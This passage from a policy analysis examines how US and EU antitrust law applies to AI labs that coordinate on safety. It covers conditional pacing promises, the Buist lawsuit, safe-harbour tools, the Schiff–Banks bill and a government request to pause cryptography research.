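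The plaintiffs can answer with *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a group of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them and asked each to impose conditions, such as minimum ticket prices, on competing cinemas. The distributors largely went along. Nobody proved that they had discussed it with each other, but the Supreme Court said that joining in, knowing the others had received the same invitation, was enough to show a conspiracy. Making the invitation public is no defence either. In 1990 the federal appeals court that covers California held that oil companies' public price announcements could help prove a conspiracy.

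The July statement may also help the plaintiffs show that slowing made sense for one lab only if the others did the same. According to So, the plaintiffs quote the statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If a lab slowed despite that pressure, that would suggest it expected the others to follow. But the film distributors had changed their contracts, and the plaintiffs need comparable evidence that the labs changed their development plans.

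Lehane's confirmation of private talks is the most useful fact the plaintiffs have, because it shows that competitors were in contact before the public statements. The talks were probably lawful if the companies compared ways of testing models, but if they compared training schedules, the plaintiffs may not need the essay as evidence. Lehane named only Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the case against SpaceXAI looks weaker than the others.

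The argument about the waiver is less persuasive, because a person who says an agreement would need legal permission may be describing one that does not yet exist. If courts treated such remarks as confessions, companies would stop raising legal doubts in public.

**Proof of injury.** The subscribers buy directly from the companies, so *Illinois Brick* is not an obstacle, but timing is. Suppose a $20 monthly subscription would gain $2 in value each month under competition but gains only $1 under a slowdown agreement. After a year, the monthly shortfall is $12 and the total loss is 1 + 2 + … + 12 = $78, or $234 after trebling. After six days, the loss is a few cents at most. A court also would not accept the $2 figure without evidence of how fast the models would have improved if each lab had decided alone.

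There has been little visible sign of a slowdown since. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and METR estimated that month that the company's progress had sped up. The defendants can use this to deny both the injury and the agreement. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would have been even faster without the agreement. An injunction would be easier for them to justify than damages, because it requires proof only of a threatened loss. A court could forbid the labs to coordinate their pace, but it would be unlikely to order them to develop faster.

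Firms may jointly ask for a law that harms their competitors. The Supreme Court protected such lobbying in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), where railroads had campaigned for laws against lorry companies, and again in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). The July statement is a request for government help, so this doctrine should protect it, and parts of Amodei's essay have a good claim to the same protection. The plaintiffs have tried to avoid this problem by excluding the companies' requests to government from their claim. They may still be able to use those requests as evidence, since the Court said in *Pennington* that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of other conduct.

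The protection for petitioning the government does not cover an agreement among labs to restrict their own work while they wait for a response. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor people in Washington jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, and many people sympathised with them, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se because the lawyers had restricted supply themselves to get that legislation. Labs that agreed to stop training until Congress passed a safety law would be doing something very similar.

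*Buist* was less than three months old in early December 2026. The main early test in such a case is a motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they plausibly show an agreement. On the public record, the defendants have a slightly stronger argument on that question. If the case survives the motion, the plaintiffs can demand records of the private talks, which would matter far more than anything the executives posted.

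### Promises that depend on other labs

A lab that decides independently to slow development is safe under US antitrust law. It is nearly as safe in Europe, where a dominant firm can abuse its position by limiting technical development, but a firm that holds back its own model usually helps its rivals. A signed agreement between labs to slow down carries the most legal risk. Conditional promises, in which a lab says it will slow down if the others do, fall between these cases and are harder to assess.

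| What the labs do | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One lab slows down and gives its own reasons | Lawful | Almost always lawful |
| One lab offers to slow if others do, and nobody responds | No section 1 agreement, some risk from the FTC | Some risk if rivals take the offer into account |
| Several labs publish matching conditional promises | Unclear, and worse if they then slow down | Probably unlawful if they then slow down |
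| Labs sign an agreement to slow down | Probably illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object |
| Labs adopt an open safety standard and each launches when it passes | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if voluntary and transparent |

Anthropic has said that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so. That statement belongs in the second row until someone accepts it, because Section 1 does not cover an offer alone. The Federal Trade Commission can act before an offer is accepted, under its own statute. It did so against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts that had only one rival. On a 2004 call with investors, Valassis's chief executive explained in detail how the company would raise its prices, and said it would return to a price war if the rival did not respond in kind. The company settled in 2006.

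Anthropic's promise differs from that one because it names no price or date and policymakers have good reason to want to hear it. A more detailed promise, such as "We will delay our March model by eight weeks if OpenAI delays its own," would be riskier because it would give OpenAI all the detail it needs to accept while adding almost no information about safety for the public.

A lab's promise can also become part of an agreement later. If OpenAI and Google responded with promises on the same conditions and all three labs then slowed down, a plaintiff could argue that they had reached an agreement in stages. In the US, the plaintiff would have to show that the firms consciously committed themselves to a common scheme. EU law also covers looser coordination, known as a concerted practice. Under *T-Mobile Netherlands*, a concerted practice would be easier to prove if the labs had talked privately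 beforehand.

Embedded evaluators make it harder to distinguish independent conduct from an agreement. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any pacing commitment, and a lab that decides on its own to admit them makes no agreement with its competitors. But if the same evaluators worked inside several labs and published what they saw, each lab could watch the others slow down and respond without any contact between executives. Both legal systems generally allow a firm to observe its competitors and adapt to them. With so few labs at the frontier, some might slow down this way. The legal risk would be much greater if the labs had chosen the evaluators together for that purpose, or if the evaluators privately told one lab what another was about to do.

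## Whether labs need legal protection to cooperate on safety

Labs that share jailbreaks they have found run much less legal risk than labs that agree to pause AI development, but a cautious lawyer may advise waiting in both cases. Some people want the enforcement agencies to explain what cooperation they will tolerate, and others want Congress to exempt safety cooperation from antitrust law. The case for either depends on how much useful cooperation labs would undertake if antitrust law weren't stopping them.

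### The evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation

Most of the evidence is testimony from labs and people close to them. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. According to Just Security, lab employees speaking off the record often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for the lack of cooperation. In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbour, those lawyers would let ordinary employees of different labs collaborate very little. These accounts agree, but many of the speakers want the law to change, and nobody has counted the projects that labs dropped because of antitrust concerns.

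The most specific evidence is Chris Meserole's testimony that antitrust concerns had kept members of the Frontier Model Forum from discussing how to counter distillation. But countering distillation would protect the members' revenue as well as the public, and *Fashion Originators' Guild* gives their lawyers good reason to worry about it. His testimony is weaker evidence that labs need legal protection for safety work with no commercial value.

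Felstead also suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. That is possible, but neither company would want to show a competitor its next product even if the law allowed it.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaborations among competitors. This made the law harder to interpret, but the frontier labs lost less than some accounts imply. The guidelines did not mention AI or bind the courts. One of their "safety zones" covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of a market, which would have excluded any project between the leading providers. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts were close substitutes for it, and two labs might have qualified under it. Neither zone protected agreements that were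 illegal per se.

Cooperation continued after the withdrawal. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, and the joint tests followed that summer. By September 2026, OpenAI was holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind and said it didn't need a waiver. The labs might have done more under clearer rules, but antitrust law has not prevented them from cooperating.

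Neither federal agency is known to have brought a case against labs for safety work. That could mean the legal risk is small, or that lawyers have stopped every project that might have provoked a case. Private plaintiffs brought the one prominent lawsuit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, which concerns slower development and so shows little about the risk of sharing threat reports. The suit also shows why reassurance from the agencies would not be enough, since they can't stop a customer from suing.

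### Risk, caution and excuse

Even a small legal risk can deter safety work because most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a joint testing project is worth $2 million to a lab and $100 million to the public. The lab's lawyers see a 5 per cent chance of a lawsuit, which would cost $20 million to defend and carry a 10 per cent chance of losing $300 million in trebled damages. The expected cost, in millions of dollars, is

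0.05 × (20 + 0.10 × 300) = 2.5

so the lab abandons a project that would have been well worth doing. If a losing defendant had to pay only single damages of $100 million, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million and the lab would go ahead. But if the project were worth only $1 million to the lab, single damages would not save it. The lab could still blame antitrust law, when its real problem would be that safety work did not pay enough.

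Lawyers have good reason to advise against a joint promise to delay models, because the legal risk is serious. Clearer guidance could reduce the caution behind refusals to share an attacker's network address or to test a model that anyone can buy.

Antitrust law does not stop a lab from testing its own model for longer, publishing an account of its own accident or admitting outside evaluators, so it is a poor excuse for failing to do these things. A lab may reasonably fear that such steps would lose it customers to a less careful competitor, but an exemption for information sharing would not remove that fear. Just Security acknowledges that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the labs from cooperating.

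Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, makes an argument for protection that holds even if some of the complaints are excuses. Once companies can coordinate without legal risk, Gandhi said, "they lose the excuse for staying silent" (quoted in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, published by Senator Adam Schiff's office in 2026). This is a good argument for protecting threat reports, because a false excuse keeps information from the public and a narrow exemption does customers almost no harm. It is much weaker for slowdowns, because labs could misuse that protection to hold back products people want.

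### The case for protection and the case against

People who want guidance or a safe harbour argue that researchers need quick answers. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak may want to call a counterpart at another lab that afternoon, and a lawyer who has to analyse market shares first will probably say no. Start-ups have less money for such legal advice. Just Security reports that RAND, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center were among those who asked the agencies for guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute usually argues for less regulation, so support for guidance extends beyond people worried about AI catastrophes.

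Felstead would go further and have Congress protect some pauses. A pause would have to respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, through a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review. This proposal takes account of the public's interest in competition and leaves ordinary cartel law in place for everything else the labs do.

The opponents' best argument is that the AI companies seeking an antitrust exemption want to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quoted FTC chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust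 exemption together. He said such companies want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

Combining regulation with an antitrust exemption would be dangerous for new competitors, because regulation can make it more expensive to enter the market and an exemption can let the firms already there agree to compete less. Today's leading companies would gain from both, even if their executives sincerely feared an accident. Ferguson's objection is less persuasive against a narrow exemption for exchanging jailbreaks, because every lab would remain as free to compete as before. He also dissented when the FTC withdrew the collaboration guidelines in 2024, so he may be more open to guidance than to an exemption.

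Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the exemption request a "ruse" and propose their own way to structure safety talks. There is a good case for that view, because labs can already take most precautions separately and can ask Congress to impose the rest on everyone. An exemption would instead let competitors settle the terms privately, which is the part of the arrangement that customers and start-ups have most reason to fear. Still, "ruse" implies bad faith, and Anthropic has also asked for laws that would bind it.

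Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, objected in October to a "constitution" that AI leaders had signed to police themselves. She called big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" and wanted Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Khan and Ferguson disagree about much, so the labs can't expect a change of president to solve their problem.

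In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' answers on whether AI developers need special legal protection to coordinate a slowdown in development. Most rejected an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One expert doubted that Congress could write a coherent exemption but also wished for more confidence in today's agencies. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown their incentives would not keep people safe. At least one would consider an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one would start a slippery slope. The Chamber chose the experts and did not count the answers it published, so the poll is better evidence of how antitrust specialists reason than of how many hold each view.

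If the agencies promise to weigh safety against harm to competition, they may be promising something that *Professional Engineers* forbids. One expert raised this problem, and it applies to guidance too. The agencies can explain how they classify an exchange of jailbreaks and say which cases they do not plan to bring, but they can't make a slowdown agreement lawful by describing its benefits.

### What the existing tools can do

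Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, thinks people debating a waiver understate what labs can do now. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight. The table compares the main American routes with two proposals and with the nearest European and British equivalents.

| Tool | What it can cover | Speed | Protection |
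|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Whatever the agencies describe | Slow to write, quick to use | Some comfort, no immunity |
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | One proposed project | Often months | Agency's current view only |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Notice within 90 days of signing | Rule of reason, single damages |
| Defense Production Act agreement | Plans the government approves for national defence | About three months in 2020 | Defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims |
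| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Cyber threats and defences | Immediate while in force | Exemption |
| Schiff–Banks bill | Six AI risks, including joint delays | Immediate once law | Exemption, if the labs prove their purpose |
| Statute ordering the conduct | Whatever Congress requires | As slow as Congress | Strongest |
| EU informal guidance | New or unresolved questions | Varies | Comfort, no immunity |
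| UK ministerial order | Agreements with a compelling public-policy reason | Fast in an emergency | Exclusion from the ban on agreements |

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Neither binds a private plaintiff or a state attorney general. Just Security says both often take months, which is too slow for an urgent vulnerability. But in March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about Covid health projects within seven days of getting the necessary information.

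Labs also do not need a new letter for every jailbreak, so the wait for one matters less than it seems. They could ask once about a standing procedure that sets who may talk, which facts they may share and who removes the commercial details. Even if the answer took four months, it would then cover thousands of exchanges. This is the obvious request for labs that believe uncertainty is their main obstacle.

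The agencies could help everyone at once by replacing the withdrawn guidelines, and on 23 February 2026 they opened an inquiry into doing so. In April the administration promised to help companies coordinate against distillation. By late summer the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security, according to Just Security, and the Chamber's experts were still asking for it in November. The agencies have done something similar before. In 2014 they issued a statement on cyber threats after finding that lawyers' advice had made companies hesitant to share information, and Congress added an antitrust exemption 20 months later.

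**Joint research.** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages for the conduct they disclosed. A defendant can also recover legal fees from a plaintiff who brought a frivolous claim. In the testing example above, the limit on damages was enough to make the project worthwhile.

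The notification procedure suits a planned programme of joint tests better than a phone call about a new attack. A Just Security article argues that the procedure will generally be unavailable because formal contracts do not fit such fast-moving work. That seems too pessimistic, since labs could sign one general testing agreement in advance. The more serious gap is that the Act does not protect labs that agree to pause, because, as Felstead points out, it excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests amending it to cover restrictions tied to a demonstrated risk.

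The Defense Production Act could in principle protect a pause without new legislation. The government must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. It must then approve a voluntary agreement among the companies, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records. Companies that act within the approved agreement can use it as a defence against antitrust claims.

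In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency approved an agreement of this kind for medical supplies, about three months after a public meeting on the draft. AI labs could make such an agreement only if the government wanted them to coordinate, and an administration that sees the exemption request as an attempt to keep out competitors is unlikely to want that. This requirement may be a strength of the Act, because it prevents labs from starting an agreement on their own.

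**Cyber threats.** The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats and defences, or help each other deal with threats, for a cybersecurity purpose. Sharing details of a jailbreak that lets someone write malware has a fair chance of qualifying. Sharing a test result showing that a model can help make a toxin probably doesn't qualify, and jointly delaying a release certainly doesn't.

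The exemption is also legally unstable. The Act lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress revived it with short extensions, one of which ran to the end of September 2026. ArcaMax reported in June that a House draft would renew it through fiscal year 2035, but that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. A lab's lawyer would have to check that the exemption is in force before the lab relied on it.

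**Europe and Britain.** The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, and in April 2020 it used a comfort letter to tell makers of generic drugs how they could cooperate on hospital medicines. Such a letter does not bind national courts. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has an open-door policy for environmental agreements and does not expect to fine firms that discussed their plans with it. It has no equivalent policy for AI safety. British ministers can go further and exclude an agreement from the Chapter I ban by order for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, as they did for supermarkets in March 2020.

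American labs would need this European and British help even if Congress exempted them from US antitrust law. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), American exporters told the EU Court of Justice that a US statute gave their export association such an exemption. The Court replied that the statute allowed the association but did not require it, so the exporters could have obeyed both systems. For the same reason, an American exemption for AI slowdowns would probably not protect labs in Europe.

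### The Schiff–Banks bill

On 23 July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect both threat sharing and joint delays. House members introduced a companion bill the same day. The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese distillation, but its text covers much more than that. Google was the only frontier lab on the list of supporters that Schiff's office published.

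The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in a way that seriously threatens national security
- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down AI
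- autonomous improvement of AI that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms
- certain kinds of vulnerability to unauthorised access

Under the bill, companies could exchange information and assistance on these risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce them. The fifth category covers the danger that most concerned Amodei in September, so the bill would have allowed much of the American part of his plan two months before he published it.

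For a joint delay, the labs would have to send the Justice Department written notice describing the risk and the restriction. They would not need its approval, and they could stop work the same day because the bill sets no waiting period. The bill also sets no maximum length for the delay. The department would have to keep the notice confidential, so a deployer waiting for a model might never learn that the labs had agreed to hold it back.

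The labs would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk, with at most an insubstantial part of the action serving any other purpose. This could be hard to prove for a slowdown, because labs want to delay together to avoid the loss of customers that comes from delaying alone. A court might treat avoiding that loss as a commercial purpose, or it might accept that the labs are delaying for safety and coordinating because of competition. The bill does not specify which reading applies, and its protection for pauses may depend on the answer.

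Because the exemption is a defence that the labs must prove, it also would not spare them a lawsuit. If it cut the chance of losing in the earlier example from 10 per cent to 2, the expected cost would be

0.05 × (20 + 0.02 × 300) = 1.3

or $1.3 million, only slightly less than under the rule of single damages. Most of what remains is the cost of defending the case. For ordinary joint testing, then, the 1984 research statute may already offer nearly as much protection as the new bill would.

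The bill's exemption for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but these limits do not apply to joint delays. Suppose three labs agree to limit a new model to trusted partners for six months, and they choose no partners that compete with them in coding tools. The excluded competitors could argue that the labs had a purpose besides safety, but they could not rely on the bill's language about boycotts.

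Once the labs had proved their purpose, the Justice Department could stop a delay only by showing that the delay would probably increase the listed security risks overall. Harm to customers would not be enough. Representative Bob Latta offered an earlier version in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which gave the government more power. It required labs to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and they lost their immunity if either agency determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

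The July text gives labs more certainty but protects customers less. A Just Security article, whose authors advised the sponsors, calls abuse "highly unlikely" because of the bill's combined safeguards: the burden of proof, internal controls on shared information, advance notice of delays and the Justice Department's power to seek injunctions. That judgment is reasonable for threat reports. For joint delays, Congress could restore the June safeguard, extend the ban on boycotts and make each delay expire after, say, 60 days unless the Justice Department renewed it.

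The bill has not advanced far, and PolicyRisk (2026) lists no roll-call vote on the Senate version. Earlier in the year, before further negotiations, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), which Congress was still working on in early December. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January, the sponsors will have to start again, with Democrats in control of both houses.

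### From permission to obligation

By November, Amodei was emphasising laws that would bind the labs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing of the frontier. It also describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), these include a 14-day version of the speed limit.

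A binding legal limit on how fast labs develop AI would largely solve the antitrust problem in the US, because no lab would need a competitor's promise to slow down. Labs would still break antitrust law if they agreed to go slower than the limit required, or if they used compliance meetings to discuss launch dates. The limit would also bind a lab that refused to join a voluntary pause, which an antitrust exemption can't do.

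Ferguson's concern about barriers to entry would remain, since a large lab can pay for audits and embedded evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But Congress would set the rules in public and could exempt small developers, whereas under an antitrust exemption the incumbents would choose the terms.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much weaker than a statute. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. A lab doesn't need antitrust protection to follow that advice. If several labs agreed to slow down, the Accord could not protect them even if it recommended the agreement, because a president's endorsement cannot suspend the Sherman Act. The administration could decline to sue, but customers and states could still sue.

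The same gap affects voluntary government testing. A recent executive order asks labs to give the government 30 days with a new frontier model before release. Just Security describes labs that would each like to give more time but fear falling behind the others. Any lab can offer 90 days on its own, but if the labs agree that all will offer 90, they have agreed to delay their products by two more months, and the government's approval of early testing does not make that agreement lawful. Congress could instead require every lab to give 90 days.

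### When the government asks

The leading case on government encouragement is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In 1935 and 1936, major oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus gasoline from independent refiners to keep it from pushing down prices. Each company took responsibility for particular refiners, known as its "dancing partners". The companies said that federal officials, who wanted to stabilise the industry during the Depression, had known about and encouraged the programme.

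The Supreme Court upheld the companies' criminal convictions. It said that even if officials had "winked at" the buying programmes or tacitly approved them, the companies would not have been immune. Congress had created a formal approval procedure in a recovery statute, and the companies had not used it. The statute was also no longer in force when most of the conduct took place. An official's request can help show that a company acted in good faith, but it can't replace the procedure Congress laid down.

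A possible modern example came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about mathematical weaknesses they had separately found in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the US government first and were withholding their methods. They had also restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both companies moved up their own switch to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

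The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' statement announced no pause. If each company decides separately to comply, it makes no agreement with the other and needs no immunity. Each has an obvious reason to comply on its own, since no lab wants to be blamed for the theft of bank records or state secrets.

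Under *Socony-Vacuum*, the agency's request would not protect the companies if they promised each other to pause. Their legal risk would still be modest. Neither company's main business is selling new methods of breaking codes, so a customer would struggle to prove a loss, and the Justice Department would be unlikely to prosecute companies for doing what another part of the government had asked. A security firm that uses the models to test encryption would have a stronger case, particularly if the companies agreed on which requests their models would refuse.

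The joint statement raises less concern. Companies that find a dangerous flaw commonly tell the people who can fix it before they publish the details, and an earlier switch to stronger encryption benefits customers. The companies would have a problem only if they had also agreed that neither would switch sooner than the other, much as the German carmakers agreed to clean exhaust less thoroughly than they could.

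Jointly following a request to pause all frontier training would be much riskier, because the pause would hold back the companies' main products. The government has safer ways to coordinate a response. It can order each company to stop, if a statute gives it that power, much as it used an export order to restrict Anthropic's models in June. It can also approve an agreement under the Defense Production Act and supervise the meetings. If it only makes a request, each company should answer separately and record its own reasons, and officials should avoid telling one company what another has promised.
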